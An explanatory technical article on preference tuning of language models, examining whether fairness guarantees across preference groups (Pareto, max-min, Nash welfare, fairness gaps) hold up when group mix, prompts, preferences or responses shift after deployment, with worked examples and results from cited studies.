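# Does fairness across preference groups survive distribution shift at deployment?

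## Preference groups, fairness guarantees and how deployment differs from the data

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model so that people like its responses better. Raters choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and developers train the model on many of these choices. Some raters want short replies and others want thorough ones, and people of different ages, religions or politics often choose differently when a prompt touches on a subject that divides them. A preference group is a set of people who tend to rank responses alike. Researchers define these groups by demographics, stated values or clusters in people's ratings.

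A model tuned on everyone's pooled choices tends to serve the largest group. Since 2024, researchers have proposed training methods with a fairness guarantee, which is a proof or measurement showing that the tuned model neglects no group. The guarantee rests on one set of comparisons that particular people made between particular responses. After release, the model has new users, receives new prompts, and writes responses that no rater has judged. These changes are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data behind a model and the conditions of its use. Some guarantees survive some shifts, and determining which requires exact definitions of both.

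### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference tuning is part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on raw text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference tuning, which mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. By 2026 several developers had added a step in which they train specialist models and distill their skills into one final model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each drew on more than ten specialists. A fairness guarantee may therefore apply to a preference-tuned model that later training changes.

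The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a reward model, a model that developers train on human comparisons to give each response a score predicting how much people will like it. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its original form every item has a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into a formula in which only the difference between scores appears:

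P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. A response has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons can therefore show which response a group prefers and, with enough of them, by how much, but not how satisfied the group is in absolute terms. This is a problem for any guarantee that compares satisfaction between groups.

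The formula also assumes one set of scores for everybody. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single reward model trained on data from several groups converges on the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They then measured the effect, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. With equal numbers in the two groups, the reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance.

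Pooling can also hide a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. Half the population values them at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half at 0, 1/2 and 1. Without labels showing who made which choice, the responses tie in every pairwise comparison, and an arbitrary tie-break may pick A or C, which gives half the people 0. With the labels, a developer can learn each half's rewards separately and see that B gives everyone 1/2.

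Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, can describe what pooling does. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if training could set each response's score independently, Bradley–Terry training would rank responses as the Borda count does, by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival. The Borda count tends to favor responses that few people strongly object to. It also respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one scores higher.

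Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. As a result, they can misrank two responses even when everyone prefers the same one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for reward models that are linear in fixed features of the response. Fitting all the comparisons at once favors those that are most numerous or weigh most in the loss, which can reverse a unanimous preference. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to richer reward models and sought a remedy in the design of the comparison dataset. These failures can occur with complete data and no distribution shift, so the absence of shift is not evidence that a model was fair to begin with.

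### From a reward model to a policy

A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Methods for turning preferences into a policy differ in how they control the distance between the tuned policy and the model it started from. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the tuned policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the tuned policy's probability for a response and the starting model's. It is expressed in nats.

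Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × (KL divergence of π from the starting model π₀)

where β is a positive number that sets how costly it is to move away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the responses, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. For a given reward model the best policy has a known form:

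π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose one response scores 0.2 higher than another. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response against the other by e², about 7. With β = 0.05 the factor is e⁴, about 55. A small scoring error that disadvantages one group can therefore cause a large difference in what the model writes. Halpern and colleagues also point out this danger.

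Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that the reward appears as β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. Developers can then train the policy on the comparisons directly, by minimizing

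−log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)))

for each pair in which the rater preferred y₁. This does away with the reinforcement learning loop but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, and it ties training to a fixed set of response pairs. When those pairs come from some other model, as they do in many public datasets, the data do not match the starting model from the outset. Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first training the starting model on the preferred responses.

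Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's parameters. It draws n responses from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Researchers usually give its KL divergence from the starting model as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.62 for n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound and can be far from the true value. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs and the reward model scores one higher than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40 at n = 10 and grows without limit as n increases.

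The formula is nearly right when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws (that is, when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1). This is a reasonable assumption for a page of prose but not for a yes-or-no answer. So when a study plots a group's benefit against the KL divergence that the formula gives for best-of-n, the plot may overstate how far the policy has moved.

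### What the guarantees promise

All the guarantees considered here can refer to group value, the average benefit that a policy gives one group over a stated distribution of prompts:

V(π, g) = average of r(x, y, g), with prompts x from the stated distribution and responses y from π

The reward r(x, y, g) now includes a group label, g. The definition depends on the prompts, the responses and the group's preferences, all of which can change after training. The group's size is not part of the definition.

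One policy dominates another when it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal when no available policy dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal when no available policy is better for every group. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states these definitions for dimensions of quality, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they apply unchanged to groups. A Pareto optimal policy can still give one group everything and another nothing, provided that any help for the second group would make the first worse off.

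The max-min guarantee is that the lowest group value, the minimum of V(π, g) over all groups g, is as high as the available policies allow. A max-min policy is weakly Pareto optimal, since a policy that was better for every group would also raise the minimum. To train one, Chakraborty and colleagues repeatedly find the group with the lowest value and update the policy in that group's favor. In one of their tests, GPT-4 judged responses on behalf of a majority and a minority group. It preferred the max-min model's responses to the untuned model's 57.5% of the time for the majority and 60% for the minority. For a model tuned on a single reward, learned from data with ten majority examples for each minority example, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. The 15-point gain for the minority is encouraging but imprecise, because the test used only fifty prompts.

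Which group counts as worst off depends on a convention, because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of anyone's reward. Zhong, Gao and colleagues add the same constant to every group's reward and state their results relative to that convention. Adding a different constant for each group would not change any predicted choice, but it could change which group is worst off.

The fairness gap is the largest difference between groups on a chosen measure. Two common measures come from research on fair classifiers, programs that sort people or cases into categories. In the notation of *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), with h for the classifier's prediction, a for the group and y for the true outcome:

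- Demographic parity: the average prediction is the same in every group, E(h | a) = E(h).
- Equalized odds: the average prediction is the same in every group among cases with the same true outcome, E(h | a, y) = E(h | y).

Demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier when the true outcome is more common in one group than in another. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds, which avoids this by letting predictions depend on the group only through the true outcome.

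Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, extended both measures to reward models. They define the prediction as the probability that the reward model gives to the response the rater preferred, so demographic parity comes close to requiring equal accuracy in every group. They also prove a certificate, which is a bound on the gap that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. A policy can have a small gap and still serve every group poorly. For example, a policy worth 0.2 to each of two groups has no gap.

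### Five mismatches

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, break preference data into parts, each of which can differ at deployment. The parts are the proportions in which the groups' data are mixed and, within each group, the prompts, the pairs of responses to each prompt, and the members' choices between them. Sampling error adds to these differences and is present even when nothing changes, because a finite dataset represents each part imperfectly.

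| Mismatch | What differs | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The sample differs by chance from the population behind it | Thirty raters give a blurred picture of a small group's tastes |
| Group-mix shift | The proportions of the groups | An app that began with students spreads to pensioners |
| Prompt shift | What people ask | An election fills a general assistant with political questions |
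| Preference shift | Which response people prefer, for the same prompt and the same pair | Users tire of the long apologies that raters once liked |
| Response shift | The responses to be judged | The tuned model writes longer and more flattering replies than any that raters saw |

Jian and Yang's proposed method guards against changes in the group mix, the prompts and the preferences. It leaves out response shift because the response pairs in an existing dataset are fixed. Halpern and colleagues say a reward model must generalize to unseen responses, unseen prompts and a wider population. They do not list a change of mind among people already sampled. Neither account covers all five rows of the table.

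Developers cause response shift whenever they optimize a policy against a reward model, whereas users and events change the prompts, preferences and group proportions. If developers optimize far enough, the score keeps rising while the true benefit falls, which is known as overoptimization. A single launch can also create several mismatches at once. If a company tunes a model on office workers' comparisons and then offers it to schools, the model will serve different people who ask different questions, and the company can't tell from a drop in measured fairness alone which change caused it.

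### Why a change in the group mix does no harm by itself

Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the raters but 50% each of the users, and nothing else differs. Each policy has the same value for each group in both populations, because V(π, g) does not depend on how many people belong to g. A policy that dominated another still does, and each policy's lowest group value is unchanged. Pareto and max-min guarantees therefore hold exactly as before, and fairness gaps between pairs of groups stay the same.

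Overall averages do change with the mix of groups. The reward model that Chakraborty and colleagues trained on ten-to-one data was right on 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's. Its overall accuracy would be about 69% among users in the same ten-to-one proportion but 56.8% among equal numbers, even though its accuracy within each group is the same. A training objective that contains an average also depends on the mix. One objective in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) combines the loss of the worst-off group with a weighted average of all the groups' losses. Unlike the worst-group part, the average part depends on the mix and suits only the group weights that the developer chose.

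How a gap is defined can also matter. Demographic parity in the form above compares each group with the overall rate, which depends on the group proportions. If two groups have rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the lower rate is 0.1 below the overall rate when the groups are equal in size and 0.18 below it when the higher-rate group makes up 90% of the total. The difference between the two groups is 0.2 in both cases.

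This reassuring result depends on the groups being drawn correctly. Suppose a policy is worth 0.9 to half of a group and 0.4 to the other half, so its value to the group is 0.65. If the less satisfied members come to make up 80% of the group, that value falls to 0.50, although nobody's tastes or questions have changed. This change within one group is in substance a group-mix shift between two subgroups that the original grouping didn't separate. Jian and Yang note that Group DRO, the standard worst-group method, treats the distribution within each group as fixed.

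Clustering adds a further uncertainty, because real raters may not fall into distinct types. Chakraborty and colleagues assign each person to the cluster whose reward model best explains that person's choices. In their simulation, this procedure had sorted every user correctly after the fourth round, but the simulated users were designed to be of two distinct types.

A change in the mix of groups can also change the mix of prompts. Zhong, Gao and colleagues define a policy's value to every group over the same distribution of prompts. If pensioners ask more about medicine than students do, adding pensioners changes that distribution and therefore the policy's value to students. A developer can avoid this by measuring the policy's value to each group over the prompts that its own members write. Otherwise, the change in users also causes prompt shift, which can do much more damage than a change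 in the group mix alone.

### When the prompts change

An invented example shows how much. A developer can choose between two policies, P and Q, and two groups, A and B, use the model. On everyday prompts P is worth 0.8 to each group and Q is worth 0.7 to each. On contested prompts, where the groups disagree about what a good answer looks like, P is worth 0.5 to group A and 0.3 to group B, while Q is worth 0.6 to each. The group values depend on how many prompts are contested:

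| Share of contested prompts | P for group A | P for group B | Q for each group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | P dominates Q |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Neither dominates |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | Q dominates P |

If c is the contested share, P is worth 0.8 − 0.3c to group A and 0.8 − 0.5c to group B, and Q is worth 0.7 − 0.1c to both. Group A is better off with P only when c is below 50%, and group B only when c is below 25%. So P dominates below 25%, Q dominates above 50%, and in between P is better for group A and Q is better for group B.

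Suppose 10% of the prompts in the developer's data are contested. P is then the right choice on every standard defined above except the fairness gap, which is 0.02 for P and zero for Q. At deployment, the guarantees behind that choice can hold, erode or invert. A guarantee holds if it is still true under the new conditions, as P's dominance is when 20% of prompts are contested. It erodes if it weakens or partly fails. At 40%, P is still Pareto optimal because Q does not dominate it, but it is no longer preferred by both groups. A guarantee inverts if the policy chosen under it is now worse, by the guarantee's own standard, than a policy that was rejected. At 60%, both groups would be better off with Q.

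The same shift affects different guarantees at different points. Whether P is the max-min choice depends on group B, so P stops being the max-min choice once the contested share passes 25%, well before the Pareto comparison reverses. P's fairness gap is 0.2 times the contested share, so it grows from 0.02 at 10% to 0.12 at 60%. A promise to keep the gap under 0.05 would hold up to a contested share of 25%, after which each additional contested prompt would push the gap slightly further over the limit.

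In the example, the groups' preferences and sizes stayed the same, and so did each policy's answers to each kind of prompt. The reversal does require that P and Q are the only policies available. A third policy that answered everyday prompts as P does and contested prompts as Q does would be worth 0.8 − 0.2c to both groups, which is at least as good as either P or Q for everyone at any share of contested prompts. Whether training can find such a policy depends on how flexible the model is and whether the data contain enough contested prompts to learn from. When they make up only 10% of the data, training can easily neglect them.

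## What a guarantee from finite data proves

A developer must estimate each group value from a sample of comparisons, so a guarantee from finite data has a margin of error and a small probability, usually written δ, that the true value lies outside that margin. For example, it might state that with 95% probability a policy's lowest group value is within 0.05 of the best achievable. Choi and colleagues prove a certificate of this form for reward models. Such guarantees apply to the population that the sample came from. They describe the uncertainty that exists before any shift, which can be large for a small group.

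### Testing a finished model

The simplest case is a developer who tests a finished reward model on comparisons that played no part in its training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, covers averages of n independent measurements that each lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average differs from the true one by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

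For δ = 0.05 this margin is 0.096 with 200 comparisons and 0.0096 with 20,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate only ten times as precise. Suppose the reward model predicts 70% of the test choices correctly in both a group with 200 comparisons and one with 20,000. With 95% confidence, its true accuracy is between 60.4% and 79.6% for the small group and between 69% and 71% for the large one.

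Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives a smaller margin for the small group, about 0.064. Chance can still create an apparent fairness gap. If a reward model is right 70% of the time for each of ten groups and is tested on 200 comparisons per group, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. A developer who then retrains the model to help the lowest-scoring group is responding to noise. Both methods also assume independent measurements. Two hundred comparisons from ten raters give less information about a group than one comparison from each of two hundred raters, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

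These margins apply only to a model that the developer fixed before looking at the test data. Training searches a huge range of models for one that does well on the training sample, so the chosen model's score on that sample is usually too high, and any guarantee based on that score has to allow for the search.

### A guarantee for a trained policy

Zhong and colleagues, whose example of responses A, B and C showed how pooling can hide a compromise, prove a guarantee of this kind for a policy that serves several groups. Their main method maximizes Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the group values:

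J(π) = (V(π, 1) × V(π, 2) × … × V(π, M))^(1/M)

Here M is the number of groups. Two groups with values of 0.9 and 0.1 have a Nash welfare of 0.3, while two groups with values of 0.5 each have a Nash welfare of 0.5, although the ordinary average of both pairs is 0.5. The measure rises whenever any group gains, and it penalizes very low values heavily.

The method uses comparisons labeled with the group that made them. It describes every prompt and response by a list of d numbers, called features, which could come from the internal layers of a language model. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of these features plus a fixed constant. The theory assumes that all the groups' weights lie in a shared space with r dimensions, where r is much smaller than d. For example, if groups differed only in how much they care about accuracy, warmth and length, r would be 3, even if each of those qualities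 were a combination of a thousand features.

Training proceeds in three steps:

1. Estimate all the groups' weights together. Everyone's comparisons help to locate the shared space, but each group keeps its own position within it.
2. Form a confidence set around each group's estimate, containing the weights that are compatible with its comparisons. The set is narrow in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and wide where they barely differed.
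3. Score each candidate policy by the lowest Nash welfare that any weights in the confidence sets would give it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Researchers call the last step pessimism. Without it, a policy could rank first because the estimates happened to be too high for responses that the comparisons hardly covered.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash welfare of the chosen policy falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

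C* × √( (r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of comparisons per group, or the number from the smallest group if the sizes differ. C* measures how well the comparisons cover the responses that matter. The r² term is the error from placing each group within the shared space. The next term is the error from estimating that space, which is divided among the groups, and the last comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every group at once. The constant depends on limits on the sizes of the features and weights, but not on n.

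Since n is the size of the smallest group, collecting another million comparisons from the majority does not improve this bound when the minority has supplied only 200. Sharing information between groups does not always improve it either. Estimating each group separately would replace the first two terms with roughly d. With d = 1,000 and r = 3, sharing makes those two terms about 320 for 200 groups, compared with 1,000 for separate estimation, but about 6,200 for ten groups. Leaving constants aside, sharing improves the bound only when there are more than about sixty groups, and studies of preference groups often have far fewer.

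Actual performance can be better than the bound suggests. In a simulation with three prompts, nine possible responses and 24 groups, Zhong and colleagues found that joint estimation beat separate estimation at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per group, although the bound does not clearly favor either method there. Pooling everyone's comparisons into one reward model left a substantial loss even with the most data, and giving every group equal weight did not remove it. The groups fell into three clusters with different preferences, which a single reward model could not represent.

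### What C* measures

The coverage coefficient is

C* = the largest value, over groups m, of ‖Σₘ^(−1/2) φ*‖

The vector φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses over the prompt distribution. The matrix Σₘ records how much the two responses in group m's comparisons differed on each feature. The double bars denote the length of a vector. C* is large when the best policy relies on features that hardly varied in the data.

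Suppose there are two features, detail and bluntness, and Σₘ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, so the pairs that raters saw typically differed by 1 in detail but by only 0.1 in bluntness. Multiplying by Σₘ^(−1/2) leaves the first feature unchanged and multiplies the second by 10. If the best policy has average features (1, 0), C* is 1. If it has average features (0.6, 0.8), the vector becomes (0.6, 8) and C* is about 8, even though both original vectors have length 1. The bound is then about eight times as wide, and the developer would need about 64 times as many comparisons to bring it back to the same width.

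C* involves only the best policy, and the reason lies in how the proof splits the loss. Write π* for the best policy, π̂ for the chosen one and Ĵ for the pessimistic score:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score. If the true weights lie in the confidence sets, the last bracket cannot be positive either, because the pessimistic score is then no higher than the true welfare. This leaves the first bracket, which is how far the pessimistic score is below the best policy's true welfare. That gap is small when the comparisons cover that policy's responses well.

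Zhong and colleagues also prove that no other method can avoid this dependence on coverage. For any method, there are problems on which it loses at least a constant times C√(r/n), where C is the largest coverage coefficient allowed.

### One prompt distribution throughout

This theorem assumes that the prompts in the training comparisons and the prompts used to judge the policy come from the same distribution, so it does not cover a policy that a developer chooses for one prompt distribution and runs on another. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic score on the old prompts, but another policy may have a higher score on the new ones. The middle bracket in the proof can then become positive, and the theorem does not limit its size.

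This can happen even when every group's preferences are known perfectly. In an invented example, half the prompts are about taxes and half are about schools. On each prompt, the model can favor group A or group B, which gives the favored group a value of 1 and the other 0.1, or it can compromise, which gives each group 0.5. A policy that favors A on taxes and B on schools gives each group 0.55 on average. No other deterministic policy (one that always answers a given prompt the same way) has a higher Nash welfare or a higher minimum.

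Now suppose taxes grow to 90% of the prompts. Group A's value rises to 0.91 and group B's falls to 0.19. Nash welfare is now 0.42 and the minimum is 0.19, whereas compromising on everything would still give both groups 0.5. The policy is therefore worse than compromising by both measures, the reverse of what was guaranteed. It is still Pareto optimal, because helping B would make A worse off.

The earlier example with policies P and Q needed a restricted choice of policies to produce a reversal, but here every deterministic policy was available. A randomized policy that chose between the two groups by tossing a coin at each prompt would have avoided the problem, because it would give each group 0.55 on average, whatever the mix of topics. But Zhong and colleagues' reward-based theorem covers only deterministic policies, and the randomized and deterministic policies have the same welfare score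 on the original prompts, so that score gives no reason to prefer the coin toss.

If the groups' preferences have not changed, the confidence sets remain valid, and a developer who knows the new prompt distribution can do better by using the new prompts to choose a policy again. The bound then applies to the new policy, but with C* calculated for the new prompts. C* could be much larger if those prompts call for responses unlike the ones the raters compared.

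### From welfare to Pareto optimality

A policy with the highest Nash welfare is Pareto efficient, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher Nash welfare. The chosen policy only comes close to the maximum, so it is approximately Pareto efficient. Zhong and colleagues call a policy τ-approximately Pareto efficient if no other policy leaves every group at least as well off while multiplying some group's value by 1 + τ or more.

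To see how τ depends on the welfare loss, suppose that such an alternative did exist. Its Nash welfare would exceed that of the chosen policy by a factor of at least (1 + τ)^(1/M). But if the chosen policy is within a fraction ε of the best, no policy can exceed it by a factor of more than 1 + ε. Therefore

τ ≤ (1 + ε)^M − 1

which is about Mε when ε is small. A welfare loss of 1% leaves room for one group to gain about 2% at nobody's expense if there are two groups, 10.5% if there are ten and 64% if there are fifty. This is why the theorem on Pareto efficiency has the same form as the welfare bound but with an additional factor of M.

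The percentages also depend on the conventional constant that the method adds to every reward. A rise from 1 to 1.5 is a 50% gain, but after adding 9 to both numbers it is a 5% gain. A small τ therefore does not by itself show that a group is missing out on only a little.

The max-min version of the method avoids the factor of M. It maximizes the pessimistic estimate of the lowest group value, and Zhong and colleagues prove that the resulting minimum is within the original bound of the best achievable one, with C* now calculated for the max-min policy. Since this protects only the minimum, groups above it may still miss improvements that would leave no one worse off.

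These results require each group's preferences to fit a reward score. Some preferences run in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. For these, Zhong and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a randomized choice of response that no rival choice beats on average across the groups. The margin by which a rival can beat the choice they learn is at most

8A log(4MSA²/δ) √(C*/n)

where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible responses and C* is a related measure of coverage. Take ten responses, a hundred prompts, five groups, δ = 0.05 and a C* of 1. Ensuring that no rival wins by more than 55% to 45% would then require about 148 million comparisons from each group. A language model can write vastly more than ten responses. The theorem shows that the method works in principle, but the bound is far too loose to certify a real model.

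### Pareto optimal on the sample only

Some developers compute a range of models, each Pareto optimal on the data, and choose among them afterwards instead of committing to one welfare function in advance. Súkeník and Lampert (2022) examined whether such models remain Pareto optimal outside the sample in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*. Their theory applies to any set of objectives, so each group's average loss can be an objective. It assumes that, for every available model at once, the measured loss on objective i is within a margin eᵢ of the true loss.

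Under that assumption, for every truly Pareto optimal model there is a model that is Pareto optimal on the sample and whose true loss on each objective is at most 2eᵢ higher. This is because, on the sample, either the truly optimal model is itself Pareto optimal or some Pareto optimal model is at least as good on every objective. Converting between true and measured losses adds at most eᵢ for each of the two models, which gives the 2eᵢ.

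The reverse can fail. Súkeník and Lampert prove that for any number C, however large, there is a learning problem where, with probability at least one half, some model that is Pareto optimal on the sample is worse than every truly Pareto optimal model by more than C on all objectives except one.

Their counterexample uses labels that are coin flips. The models are step functions that predict 0 or 1 along a line, and the objectives are to minimize errors and jumps. Nothing can predict a coin flip, so every model has a true error rate of 50%, and only the functions without jumps are truly Pareto optimal. Suppose a sample has four points along the line, with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. A constant function gets two wrong, a function with one jump can get one wrong, and a function with two jumps can get them all right. All three are Pareto optimal on the sample, but the jumps don't reduce errors on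 new data. More data shrinks the apparent advantage of the extra jumps but may not eliminate it, and any advantage keeps a model from being dominated.

The same thing can happen with preference groups. Suppose policy P is worth 0.7 to group A and 0.5 to group B, and policy Q is worth 0.3 to A and 0.5 to B. P dominates Q. If the sample estimate of Q's value to B is slightly too high, at 0.51, and the other estimates are exact, Q becomes Pareto optimal on the sample. A developer who chose Q to help group B would leave group A 0.4 worse off than under P and group B no better off.

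A weaker guarantee still holds. Súkeník and Lampert show that no alternative can improve on a sample-optimal model by more than 2eᵢ on every objective i at once. This is an approximate form of weak Pareto optimality. Q satisfies it because no policy is better than Q for both groups.

The full guarantee also holds if the true Pareto frontier is "ray complete", meaning it contains a model for every possible ratio between the losses. Súkeník and Lampert do not expect this condition to hold in most real problems. The condition fails whenever the lowest achievable loss on some objective is above zero. This is normal for preference data, because raters are inconsistent and no model can predict all their choices.

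Choosing a policy with a fixed welfare function is safer than picking any point on the sample's frontier. In the example, P has a measured Nash welfare of 0.59 and Q has 0.39, so a small error in B's value doesn't change the choice. Súkeník and Lampert prove a general result for functions that combine several losses into one without changing too abruptly. If a developer minimizes the largest group loss on the sample, the true largest loss will be within twice the largest margin eᵢ of the best possible. The result holds for all such functions at once, so a developer can try many different weightings of the groups without widening the margins. However, the smallest group will often have the largest margin, and the guarantee applies to the combined score rather than to each group separately. For developers who want to choose from a frontier, Súkeník and Lampert's discussion of a related problem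 suggests evaluating the candidates again on separate validation data.

### Good training results for the worst-off group

These theorems are useful only if the margins are small. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, an influential early study of group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), that the margins can be very large for some groups in large neural networks. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimizes the highest average training loss of any group. This also protects against any change in the proportions of the groups, since the worst possible mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

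Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification tasks in which a misleading cue usually predicted the right answer. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. In MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, words such as "never" usually signaled a contradiction. Each group was one combination of right answer and cue, so a model that relied on the cue would fail in the smaller groups.

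| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Worst-group accuracy in training, standard settings | Worst-group accuracy in testing, standard settings | Worst-group accuracy in testing, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 100% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 100% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 99.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO achieved its goal almost perfectly on the training data but failed on new examples from the same groups. On CelebA, its average test accuracy was 94.7%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. It improved on ordinary training's 60.0% on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on MultiNLI.

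This happens because a large network can fit every training example, for instance by memorizing the unusual ones. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so training to reduce the largest loss has little effect. Regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, restores the trade-off between groups. Sagawa and colleagues regularized by stopping training early or greatly increasing the penalty on large weights. The model could no longer fit every example, so group DRO had to give up some accuracy on other groups to protect the worst-off group. With early stopping, worst-group test accuracy rose to between 77.7% and 88.3%, while average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary training stopped early.

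On the two image tasks, a strong regularization penalty without the worst-group objective lowered accuracy on the rare groups. Ordinary training with this penalty had a worst-group test accuracy of 21.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. The kind of regularization that helped also depended on the task, since early stopping helped on MultiNLI but a stronger penalty did not.

Even with a strong penalty, group DRO on Waterbirds was 15.4 points less accurate in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point less accurate for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.027 for a group a hundred times as large, so training gives the small group more weight, to allow for the accuracy it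 is likely to lose in testing. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C = 4 overcompensated, helping the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

These were classifiers, not reward models, and human preferences are noisier than labels on photographs. But group-robust methods for preference data also minimize a loss on training comparisons, so a low training loss for the worst-off group is weak evidence of how well the model will perform for that group after release. Held-out comparisons from the same group are better evidence, subject to the error margins from Hoeffding's inequality.

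### When the minority shrinks

The objective of MaxMin-RLHF, the max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues, does not include group size. Group size still matters because training can only raise an estimated value, and a small group's estimate comes from a separate reward model trained on few comparisons. If that reward model is wrong, training will optimize the policy for something the minority doesn't want.

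In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment on movie reviews with smaller and smaller minorities. They found that the method needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups fared roughly equally. They proposed an alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, which, like the earlier method, raises the lowest group value, but adds a shared layer to the reward model. Comparisons from all the groups train this layer, and each group has its own set of weights on top of it.

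They compared the methods on two tasks with simulated groups, which Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) describe in detail in an extended version of the paper. In the movie-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score depended 70% on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. In a task using grade-school math problems, the majority's score depended 80% on brevity and 20% on correctness. The minority's depended 20% on correctness and 80% on a Socratic style, in which the answer proceeds by guiding questions. The average scores for the minority were:

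| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Math, MaxMin-RLHF | Math, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math, so every entry in the table falls well short of what was possible. On reviews, as the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, MaxMin-RLHF's score dropped by 0.08 and SharedRep-RLHF's by only 0.04.

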